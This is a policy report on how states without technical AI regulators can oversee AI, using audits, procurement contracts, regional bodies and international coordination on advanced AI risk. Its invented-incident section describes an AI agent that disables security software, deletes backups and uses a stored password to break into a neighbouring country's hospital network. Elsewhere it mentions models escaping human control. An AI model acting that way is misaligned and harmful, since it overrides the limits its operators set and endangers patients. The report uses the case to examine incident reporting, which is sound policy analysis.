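Sources disagree about why governments fail to carry out rules they sincerely adopted. In one foreword to the global index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, attributes low implementation scores to structural conditions such as financing, infrastructure, technical skills and bargaining power. In the other, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick McGovern Foundation, rejects the idea of a "capacity deficit" and puts bargaining power first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, give a third explanation, that nobody is required to check AI systems and nobody pays for the checks.

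| Cause of the gap | What should close it | Where it should be smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Staff, money and training | Richer states with experienced administrations |
| Weak bargaining power | Joint negotiation and alternative suppliers | Large markets, and rules for the state's own use of AI |
| No duty or budget to check systems | Compulsory, funded evaluation | Wherever a funder or a law demands it, rich or poor |

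Capacity explains a good deal, as the biosafety record shows. But it cannot explain why Indonesia is further from having an AI body than Rwanda, which is much poorer, or why Kazakhstan and Ethiopia use their AI bodies largely to develop the technology.

Dhar argues that governments in the Global South have little bargaining power because they have to regulate technology that they depend on and cannot yet replace. In this account, their rules stay non-binding because of that dependence rather than a lack of imagination or legal skill. Nigeria's case against Meta, in which the size of its market helped it, supports this argument, as does UNDP's finding that small island states have few vendors to choose from.

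Dhar's own examples support the argument less well. Peru has passed binding AI rules and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them, though neither country is a large market. A lack of leverage also does not explain why so few countries require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems. A ministry can publish a list of the software it uses without any concession from a foreign company, although a supplier might object to publishing how the software works.

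Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with the Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems. They counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They argue that capacity develops in response to demand, and that demand is missing because funders and governments almost never require an independent check.

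In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk, and found problems that can go unnoticed. The model's makers advertised an accuracy measure of 0.94, which described how well it ranked all children, the great majority of whom were never in danger. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its training data included none. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. By contrast, a published audit of a Brazilian hospital system informed the deployer and a regional policy programme.

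The strongest evidence for this explanation is that checks did happen in poor countries when a funder asked for them. Germany's FAIR Forward programme paid for 13 assessments, including some of systems in Uganda, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, and each found risks that the developers could act on. The biosafety record also supports the explanation, since having cases to decide seemed to matter more than the size of the budget.

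The paper should be read with caution, partly because it recommends audits and was written by auditors, one of whom, Galdon Clavell, is president of the international association of algorithmic auditors. Eticas did the 13 assessments with the developers, so they show that a donor can bring in an assessor, not that a country can gain its own. As evidence that demand creates capacity, Galdon Clavell and Magaard point to medicine, where registrations of clinical trials tripled within two years after journal editors made registration compulsory in 2005. But medicine already had thousands of trained researchers, who only had to fill in a form to register a trial.

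The paper also makes the case for the main rival to its claim, in a section that calls state capacity "the binding constraint". Both claims can be true at different stages. Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion but gives less than 0.5 per cent of it, or at most about US$21 million, to oversight and governance. A shortage of money cannot explain that split. In Rwanda, however, an assessor found that a landslide warning system needed better data on where people live and build. A donor can pay for that finding, but getting a warning from a dashboard to a village and evacuating people in time requires a working state.

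## How can a state without a technical regulator oversee AI?

A state that cannot staff an AI regulator can still find out what some systems do and change how people use them. It can assign the work to existing regulators, write conditions into contracts, use foreign assessments, share specialists with its neighbours or pay for independent audits.

Suppose a welfare ministry buys a chatbot from a foreign company to help people claim benefits. The chatbot runs on a large language model that the company rents from another firm. It works well in the capital's main language, but in a rural language it wrongly tells some seasonal workers that they don't qualify, and many of them give up. Different ways of overseeing AI would catch different parts of this problem, and some would miss it altogether.

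### Regulators that already exist

The Cayman Islands has 89,000 people, a small civil service and no AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the territory's digital strategy, argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that creating one would be "illogical at our scale". The strategy aims to equip two existing bodies to oversee AI: the financial services regulator, which already applies risk-based rules, and the Ombudsman, which already deals with cross-border compliance.

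A state without a technical regulator can oversee AI through its existing regulators. A central bank that licenses a lender can usually demand its records and question its staff, whether a clerk or a program turned an applicant down. It doesn't need an AI law to ask why the lender keeps rejecting people from one district. Nigerian authorities likewise used general competition and data protection law to penalize Meta.

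Richer countries mostly rely on existing bodies to oversee AI too. Across the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only nine of the 144 bodies with a role in AI governance are dedicated AI regulators, and four in five are older than their AI mandate. One drawback is that the people who can test a model often can't penalise anyone for it. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something similar, but none has assigned that body to monitor breaches of its bans.

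Using an existing body costs little because it already has an office, a budget and legal powers, and needs only training and perhaps a few specialists. Small places can also move fast. Deasey-Weinstein writes that Cayman can get every relevant decision-maker into one room and try out an approach within months.

But Cayman is a rich financial centre with an experienced regulator, and the approach is still a plan. Many Latin American and Caribbean countries have no data protection authority or law, according to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that studied the region for Canada's development research centre. Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states, where they exist, have between one and five technical staff.

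Splitting oversight among several bodies also creates gaps between them. UNDP reports that Trinidad and Tobago has trouble coordinating the institutions that share AI oversight there.

### Conditions in the contract

A purchasing contract can bind a foreign supplier that has no office in the country, and a ministry can sign one without waiting for parliament. People whom UNDP consulted in Trinidad and Tobago singled out purchasing for this reason. UNDP's staff also found that many of the important decisions about AI are made during purchasing.

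For the benefits chatbot, the ministry would want at least four things in writing:

- **Tests before launch**, in every language that claimants use, with a right to refuse delivery if the results are poor
- **Access to logs**, so that officials can read what the chatbot told people
- **Disclosure** of the underlying model, the subcontractors and the countries where they process data, with advance notice of any change that could affect who qualifies
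- **Exit terms** that return the ministry's data and let it leave without losing the service overnight

Shareef has proposed similar requirements as international standards for systems that decide who is eligible for a service. They include logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a human reviewer with real authority to overturn a decision, and a copy of the model held by a third party for release under agreed conditions. Two of the five requirements already come with open-source code, so a regulator with three staff would not have to write everything itself.

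Chile has the most developed version of this approach. ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, first issued guidance on buying AI in 2023 and updated it in March 2026. OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) summarises the current version, which advises public bodies to carry out ethical, legal and technical assessments before opening a tender and proposes contract clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection assessments and security. ChileCompra and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez also developed standard tender terms, with support from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm, as described in OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*. Suppliers must meet the ethical requirements in those terms to sell the state fraud detection or user profiling.

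The directive is not binding, however, and the OECD's entry lists only expected results, although the first version is three years old. Chile's experience is therefore good evidence that a purchasing agency can write such clauses, but not yet that they change what suppliers deliver. The Dominican Republic's purchasing office, the DGCP, took a similar step in its *Recomendaciones generales para la contratación de servicios o soluciones tecnológicas* (2024), which asked public bodies, including ministries, local governments and state companies, to cover a list of AI matters in their tender documents.

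A lawyer can draft the clauses in a few weeks, but using them takes more work because someone has to read the logs, and UNDP (2026) found rigid purchasing procedures and skills gaps in small island states.

The supplier may also refuse. Shareef describes a small state choosing between two credible vendors for a digital identity system, for whom the contract is "a rounding error". Such a buyer is unlikely to get access to source code, but has a better chance with terms the supplier can easily grant, such as logs and notice of changes. It can also test a chatbot without the supplier's help by typing questions into it.

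Contracts cover only what the state buys, so they don't apply to AI used by a private lender. They also leave a ministry to oversee its own project, and officials who have just announced a new service may not want to find out that it fails.

### Borrowing another country's assessment

Regulatory reliance means basing one's own decision on an assessment by a trusted foreign or regional authority. Small medicines regulators depend on it. In one scheme run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* describes, it works like this:

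1. A company whose medicine already has the approval of a trusted regulator applies in several other countries at once, with the same technical data.
2. Everyone involved signs confidentiality letters.
3. The trusted regulator's full assessment and inspection reports go to the national regulators.
4. Each national regulator checks that the product is the same one, reviews the reports within 90 days and makes its own decision.

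By December 2022, 47 countries were taking part. National regulators also learn how to assess medicines by reading the reports.

Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues work for the WHO's regional office for the Americas, which has assessed regulators across the region. In *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (2020), they found that countries with smaller populations and economies have less regulatory capacity. Capacity does not track income per person, so some fairly rich Caribbean states have very weak regulators. They advise small regulators to do three jobs well: approve products, license importers and distributors, and watch for problems once a product is on sale. They consider a national testing laboratory "not indispensable", because a state can use someone else's.

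Reliance has two firm limits in medicine. The product must be exactly the same as the one the other authority assessed, down to the factory and production line. The state must also monitor its own market, which WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists among the jobs that other authorities cannot do for it.

*Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that seven of 20 medicines regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean accepted no form of reliance on foreign approvals. The Caribbean's regional system relies on approvals from three of the seven, in Brazil, Chile and Cuba, so some regulators probably refuse because they are strong enough to review medicines themselves. The other four were in Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

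An AI version would need a trusted body that tests products and shares its full reports, and a way to prove that the system on sale is the one it tested. Proving this is hard because what the benefits chatbot says depends on the underlying model, the supplier's instructions and the documents on local benefit rules it uses. A foreign test of the model does not cover the instructions or the documents, and the supplier can replace the model at any time.

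The closest thing to a trusted tester is the international network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records to work out who did what in each. Kenya is the network's only African member. In the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and Britain led, Kenyan staff wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and annotated the Kiswahili data. But the records contain no case of Kenya running a model itself. Much the same was true of Canada, so poverty cannot be the whole reason, and either country may have chosen its role.

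Language is a bigger problem for a government that wants to rely on the results, because the automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry using those scores would get its least reliable results in the language its citizens use.

Local researchers could fill some of that gap, and the computing need not cost much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end chips for one speech recognition study, with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. But local testers lack steady funding. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined ran on grants, free credits or other support with an end date, and when that support ends, nobody retests the next version of the model.

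Relying on other countries' oversight work costs a state almost nothing, but there is still little of it to use. The EU's duties on high-risk systems, which should produce the most useful paperwork, do not start until December 2027. As Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out, the safety institutes' mandates do not cover monitoring systems already in use, such as the benefits chatbot.

### A shared regional body

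States that cannot afford their own specialists can share them. The Caribbean Regulatory System reviews medicines for 15 member states with a combined population of 17 million. It considers only medicines that a listed authority has already approved, checks that the product is the same as the approved one, and recommends it to governments, which are expected to accept or reject it within 60 days.

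*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) covers the system's first two years of assessments. One of the researchers worked for it. The system ran on a Gates Foundation grant, with one full-time officer and one or two part-timers, and had begun to charge companies fees. The median time from application to decision rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The full-time officer's post was vacant from December 2017 until March 2018, which clearly contributed to the delay, as did a change in the kind of application.

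By June 2025 the system had recommended 353 products and sent member states 742 safety reports, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). That is a lot for such a small staff, but it is less certain that people got the medicines sooner, because Liberti and colleagues had no data on how many recommendations governments took up.

Pooled bodies like this can lack legal force. The Caribbean system only makes recommendations, and in March 2025 its steering committee was still discussing the system's future as a regulatory body, according to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. African governments chose a treaty, which is slower. They agreed to create the African Medicines Agency in 2019, and it began work in October 2025. Its technical committees opened a year later, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit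 une nouvelle étape* (2026). By then, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The agency's head wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that even this agency will not replace national regulators.

The regions that most need comparable arrangements for AI do not have them. Technopolis Group found no body that coordinates AI governance across Latin America, and proposed an observatory to collect cases and good practice. The observatory would be cheap, but it could not compel suppliers to answer questions. Shareef goes further, proposing shared technical bodies, and joint bargaining with suppliers through CARICOM, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission.

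Joint bargaining is the most promising part, because a company that refuses one island may reconsider if fifteen governments ask for the same clause. The states wouldn't need a treaty, since each could write into its own contracts that a shared team may test the system and read the logs. The team would then have access without needing any powers of its own.

### Independent audits

An outside auditor can find problems that the buyer did not think to ask about. In 2021 the Inter-American Development Bank published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to get worse. Eticas, the organisation of Galdon Clavell and Magaard, did the audit using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the warning was correct for 68% of the men and 39% of the women. The system also missed too many younger women who did get worse. Eticas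 advised the hospitals to warn staff about these errors and to recalibrate the system.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme chose to fund each of their engagements in the Global South. No law or funding rule required any of these engagements. They describe the budgets as modest but give no figures. Their method for 13 lighter assessments is public, so another team can reuse the templates and questions.

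Their clients decided whether to publish, and only one of their three full audits, the Brazilian one, came out. The reports on the child-welfare model and on a system that matched job seekers to vacancies stayed unpublished. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want contracts to guarantee publication before the findings are known. They also want development funders, who spend an estimated $350–600 million a year on AI, to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Auditors would gain from such a rule, but the unpublished reports are a strong argument for it.

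A legal duty to audit does not guarantee compliance. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit.

Auditors also need access to the systems they examine. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that combines people's records and affects their access to welfare. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. Telangana's officials have drafted guidelines on buying AI, and a standard clause on outside audits would be a useful addition.

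A country's own universities can audit AI systems without a new agency, provided that somebody pays and the ministry gives them access. A University of Buenos Aires laboratory worked backwards from the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found that the training data was contaminated. In Chile, a team at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021.

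### What each route does about the chatbot

| Route | What officials could learn | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | Complaints to an ombudsman; from a data protection authority, where claimants' data goes | Unlawful use of personal data; an ombudsman can usually only recommend changes |
| Contract | Accuracy in each language before launch, and what the chatbot tells people afterwards | The launch, the payments or the whole contract |
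| Foreign assessment | Whether the underlying model is generally safe, in the languages tested | Nothing directly, but it gives them grounds not to buy |
| Regional body | Whether neighbours have found the same fault | Nothing, unless governments act on its advice |
| Independent audit | How many eligible people the chatbot turned away, and who they were | Nothing, unless the contract or a funder makes the findings count |

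The contract gives the ministry most of its power to stop the chatbot. But the right to see logs won't help unless someone checks them for the problem affecting seasonal workers. The ombudsman may never hear of it, because people who believe they don't qualify rarely complain. A foreign test probably didn't cover the workers' language either.

The ministry could find the fault cheaply and without an AI specialist. Before launch, a few experienced benefits officers who speak the rural language could write 200 questions whose answers they know, put them to the chatbot and count its mistakes. They could repeat the test after every change to the model. The ministry could also compare the number of claims from rural districts before and after launch, since a sudden fall would be a warning sign. It should keep its paper forms and telephone line, because officials will hesitate to switch off a faulty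 chatbot if it is the only way to claim.

If the user is a private lender, the state has no contract to enforce, and the central bank becomes the body with the power to act.

### Where to begin

Chowdhury and Das, the two former Bangladeshi officials, propose four commitments that should come before an ambitious AI law: government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before AI arrives, and a focus on two or three sectors. They warn that a framework nobody can enforce is itself harmful, because citizens may believe it protects them when it doesn't.

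The case for training is the easiest to accept. UNDP also calls officials' skills an underrecognised bottleneck, although it offers such training itself. Limiting the work to a few sectors is sensible and fits with using existing regulators. A government could make its strongest existing body the single regulator, place five or six specialists there and let other bodies borrow them, which would reconcile this proposal with Cayman's.

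Connecting government databases is the most doubtful starting point. Connected databases would help a ministry check whether a system is rejecting eligible people, but they also make it easier to build scoring systems like the child-welfare model that Eticas audited, which drew on seven administrative sources. Connecting them takes years, and ministries will keep buying software in the meantime. Contract terms and a list of the systems already in use should come first, because an existing purchasing office can start on both immediately.

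Starting with two or three sectors leaves harms in the others uncovered. Chowdhury and Das list facial recognition without legal authority and deepfakes used against women, and a government that began with banking and health would address neither. Ministers are also unlikely to choose the police as a first sector. General law has to cover the rest, and sometimes it can. Two civil society groups brought a constitutional challenge against the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. In 2022, court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. The groups had no AI regulator to turn to, but they had lawyers and a court willing to use technical experts.

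## What does this mean for international coordination on advanced AI risk?

Advanced AI risk is the risk of severe, possibly international harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A court or purchasing office can deal with a faulty AI system used by its own country's ministries, but no government can manage advanced AI risk alone, because a few companies in a few countries build these systems and people use them almost everywhere. Many of the governments that would have to agree on common rules wrote their own AI policy documents from templates, and those documents shape the positions they bring to negotiations.

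### How the templates treat the most capable systems

The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the announcement of a webinar for members of parliament, lists four dangers that independent experts have identified:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to nuclear command and control
- help for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
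- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The African Union's strategy barely overlaps with this list, and only misinformation clearly appears on both. According to Okolo and Raji, the strategy's drafters sorted risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' water use, and system-level risks include bias and weak data protection. Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI, and risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji defend these priorities because mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria have given Africans good reason to worry about pollution.

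ASEAN (2025) came closer in its guide to generative AI. One page, headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control and self-improving systems that pursue harmful goals. The guide refers to a "broad consensus" that the technology of the time could not pose loss-of-control risks. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. That was far from a permanent loss of control, but it makes "future consideration" look out of date. The guide's recommendations on these dangers are mild, namely sharing safety research and writing security guidance that takes account of AI-written phishing messages and code.

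The model laws contain even less on advanced AI risk. The CIS outline has no article heading for general-purpose models. In the summary of its draft Act, ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights does not mention general-purpose models, incident reporting or loss of control. The summary's most relevant item is whistleblower protection, which could help an engineer who reports a dangerous model, although most engineers in a position to do so work on other continents.

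Malaysia's proposed bill is an exception. According to Baker McKenzie, its Central AI Authority would develop ways to report incidents, support testing and take part in international technical cooperation. But Malaysia already has regulators and engineers to draw on, and the bill exempts systems used solely for defence or national security.

The gap may exist partly because the EU leaves general-purpose models to the Commission. A drafter looking for chapters that a single country could apply would naturally skip the one on those models.

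### How African governments write and talk about AI safety

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Africa. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because the collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis.

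They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. Every country scored high on development. Their safety ratings varied much more:

| Safety rating | Strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
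| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

A government can get a high rating without discussing advanced AI, because the rating covers ethics, governance and risk management in general. Most of the safety material concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. They found almost nothing on "structural" risks, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power, or advanced systems pursuing harmful goals. Morocco went furthest on advanced AI. Biological weapons fit neither category, so the study provides little evidence on whether governments have considered them.

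Of the nine countries that appear in both columns, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) have a lower rating for their speeches than for their documents, and only South Africa has a higher one. Ethiopia's drop is the largest. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Foreign drafting help may explain part of the difference, since outside consultants know that a strategy is expected to have a safety section, while ministers write their own speeches. Ghana and Rwanda both had German support, but so did Kenya, whose speeches and strategy have the same rating.

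These ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether two people rated each document independently, and they excluded some material because of language. The countries they chose are also among the continent's most active on AI, so the rest of Africa probably gives advanced AI even less attention.

Iluobe and Selvan consider whether governments are simply putting hospitals and electricity ahead of AI risks. They reject this as a full explanation because many AI harms have already reached Africa. That is a good reply for disinformation and surveillance, but a weaker one for loss of control, which a health minister could still sensibly rank below malaria. Their better explanation is that a deepfake has an identifiable victim, often a politician, and existing laws can deal with it. An official worried about an uncontrollable AI system has no obvious department to contact.

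### Does it matter what these states do?

If a government has no influence over how companies build the most capable models, its silence about them may matter little. A Zambian law on training frontier models, for example, would apply to nobody for now. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, according to a *Financial Times* figure that Iluobe and Selvan cite. Okolo and Raji report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

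Others argue that states without technical regulators matter because they vote on treaties, may host data centres, use AI systems and suffer when something goes wrong. The evidence for each reason is uneven.

A majority of countries can vote to create an international institution over a powerful state's objection, but they cannot make that state obey a treaty. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would likewise leave out the main countries developing the technology.

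The Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms is more encouraging. Importing countries, many of them poor, wanted the right to refuse modified seed and won it despite the reservations of large grain exporters. The United States never joined, but a party to the treaty can still refuse American seed. The Protocol works because it regulates entry to a country's territory, which importing countries control. An AI agreement on the same principle would set conditions for selling a system to public bodies or banks, and leave oversight of model training to the few governments that can inspect it.

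The data centre argument applies to fewer countries. A host government can inspect a building, ask who rents the chips and, in an emergency, cut the power. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a US$1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal energy. But large AI data centres need abundant, reliable electricity, which many low-capacity states lack. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are both rich, have attracted bigger projects.

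The best reasons to include these states in international coordination are how AI is used in them and the harm that can result. Iluobe and Selvan note that OpenAI's 2025 threat reporting documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election, which means an American company held the evidence. Weak networks also endanger other countries, because attackers often work through poorly defended computers to hide their location. An AI agent that escaped its operator would need somewhere to run, and a neglected government server would be an easier target than a bank's.

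On this evidence, a low-capacity state can do little about how companies train models, but it can do a good deal to secure its networks, notice incidents and share what it learns. The template laws contain little that would help with these tasks.

### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry hires a local firm to run an AI agent that manages staff accounts and software updates. The agent uses a model that the firm rents from a foreign developer. The country's AI law follows the usual template, with risk levels based on what a system is for, a list of bans and a supervising body, but no rules on general-purpose models.

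One weekend, an update fails. To finish its task, the agent disables the security software blocking it and deletes backups to free space. It then finds a stored password and uses it to enter a hospital network in a neighbouring country. Hospitals on both sides of the border lose their patient records for four days, until technicians restore them from an old offline copy.

The AI law may not require anyone to report the incident. Managing staff accounts is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the duties for high-risk systems don't apply. ASEAN notes in its guide that older rules on data breaches and cyberattacks may cover such incidents whatever the technology. The ministry would therefore report to the national computer emergency team or the data protection authority, if the country has one. No local rule would require the foreign developer to tell anyone.

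Under Kazakhstan's failure-based risk levels the agent should count as high-risk, but the health ministry might well have rated its own agent.

If the EU classed the model as posing systemic risk, its developer would also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI disclosed the July breach to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against treating this as proof that the EU system works, because the reporting duty has important limits and similar incidents could go unreported. The invented country would depend on the same uncertain duty, and on the EU deciding to share what it learned.

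*Who can demand logs?* The ministry has its own server logs, unless the agent deleted those too. The local firm has a record of the agent's instructions and actions, which the ministry can see if the contract allows it. The developer may have a record of what the model received and produced, which could explain why the agent behaved as it did. The country's supervising body can write to the developer, but a company with no office or assets there could ignore the letter. Officials would also have to act quickly, since companies don't keep such records forever.

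The first call abroad is to the neighbouring country's computer emergency team, because hospitals there are still at risk. Many national teams belong to FIRST, an international association of incident responders, and can find each other through it.

If the country has joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, as Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal have, its police can use a 24-hour network of contacts and ask another member to have data preserved quickly while they prepare a formal request. But the convention was written for crimes, and most computer offences require intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to break in. Drafters are starting to work on this area of law. EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-backed programme that works with Latin American authorities on organised crime, has produced another template that a parliament could adapt, the *Model Law on Artificial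 Intelligence and Crime* (2025).

The EU's AI Office would be the most useful body to contact if it already had a file on the model. The AI Act lets European regulators share confidential information with foreign authorities that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU, and the Institute for Law & AI discusses this as a way to inform American authorities. A country whose AI body consists of a dozen officials on loan is unlikely to have negotiated such an arrangement.

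### Similar wording is not coherence

The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly (IPA CIS) wanted its model law to give member countries common terminology and principles, which it hoped would help create a common economic space. Shared terms are useful to companies that trade across borders. To handle an incident together, governments also need to apply definitions in the same way, have contacts who respond, and be able to use evidence that another country has collected.

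The same term can refer to different risks. In the African Union's strategy, "structural" risks include unemployment and gender inequality, while for Iluobe and Selvan they include power concentration and AI systems with harmful goals. Two delegations could therefore sign a declaration on structural risks and then make different plans.

The term "incident" causes a similar problem. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires that disruption to be serious and irreversible. In the invented case, technicians restored the hospital records after four days. The OECD would probably count that as an incident, but the EU might not unless a patient came to serious harm. If countries copied different definitions, their incident totals could not be compared.

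ASEAN has begun work on the definitions. In its 2025 guide, it proposes a common understanding of what an incident is and how organisations should record and report one, and suggests using the OECD's work. It also suggests an agreed regional list of testing tools, which would help with evidence. Neither proposal requires any member country to pass a new law.

Governments have better-established international contacts for cybersecurity than for AI. ASEAN's national computer emergency teams have run a joint drill every year since 2006, and the cybercrime convention requires every member to name a contact who is always available. These arrangements cost little, and a government can test them with a phone call.

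Common templates give negotiators a starting point. Most of the copied laws have a chapter of banned uses, where a parliament could add an international ban, for example on AI that helps to make biological weapons. A supervising body, even a weak one, also gives other governments someone to invite to talks.

Diplomats may mistake these laws for evidence of oversight. Chowdhury and Das warned that unenforceable rules can give citizens false confidence, and foreign governments can make the same mistake. Suppose that forty countries with template laws reported no serious AI incidents in a year. A treaty secretariat could not tell whether no AI agent had done any damage or nobody had been looking. It might then conclude that the risk was low in the countries it knew least about. By contrast, the Cartagena Protocol's members acknowledged that about half of them lacked the necessary measures. An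 AI agreement could ask its members for evidence that is harder to fake than a copy of a statute, such as a reply to an unannounced test call within a day.

The templates are therefore a reasonable starting point for agreeing on bans, which depend mostly on wording, but a poor basis for any agreement that requires one state to trust another's inspections.

### Where these states can take part

Several international bodies now deal with advanced AI, but low-capacity states have very different roles in them.

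| Venue | What it does | Part played by low-capacity states |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion, with no binding decisions | Every UN member can attend |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts assess the evidence | Voted on its members in the General Assembly |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and research on methods | Kenya is the only African member |
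| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binds states that ratify it | Can join from outside Europe |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) | Advice, resolutions and training for legislators | Most national parliaments belong |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Campaign for a binding agreement | None as states |

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. IPU (2026) notes that it fell in the same week as the WSIS Forum on digital development and the AI for Good summit. One trip can now cover all three, which helps a poor country's travel budget, but a two-person delegation cannot attend three meetings at once.

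The UN's scientific panel on AI may be more useful to small governments. It first met in March 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared understanding of AI based on science (*The need for AI governance more urgent than ever*, The Manila Times, 2026). A ministry with no AI specialists could use the panel's assessments instead of paying a consultant to summarise the research. However, the panel has no power to inspect models, so it depends on what developers and richer governments publish.

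Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It has played a modest part in the network's joint tests, but it has working relationships with people who test the most capable systems, which the invented country lacks. Other African governments could reach these testers through Kenya at little cost, if Kenya agreed to pass on findings and questions.

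In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general expected the bloc's leaders to adopt a declaration creating an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and expected it to be formally established by early 2026 (Malay Mail, 2025). The network could help members without a safety institute, provided that Singapore and other richer members share their testers as well as their reports.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding treaty among these venues. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but none of the first ten signatories was African or Latin American. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It has no specific rules for frontier models, but it requires each member to have an oversight mechanism with the necessary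 powers, expertise and resources. A low-capacity state could not honestly claim to meet this sensible requirement without spending money. Members must also report on what they have done, so the treaty's value will depend on how closely other members review those reports.

Parliaments can also coordinate through the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). Its *Artificial intelligence* includes "potential extinction-level events" among the risks of AI and calls for a response that specifically involves the Global South. The IPU's 2026 issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, sets out practical steps for legislators on accountability, international cooperation and public safety. But the webinar on extreme risks opened with an Australian speaker, and only one of the five current or former legislators listed as speakers came from the Global South (Costa Rica). None came from Africa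 or Asia.

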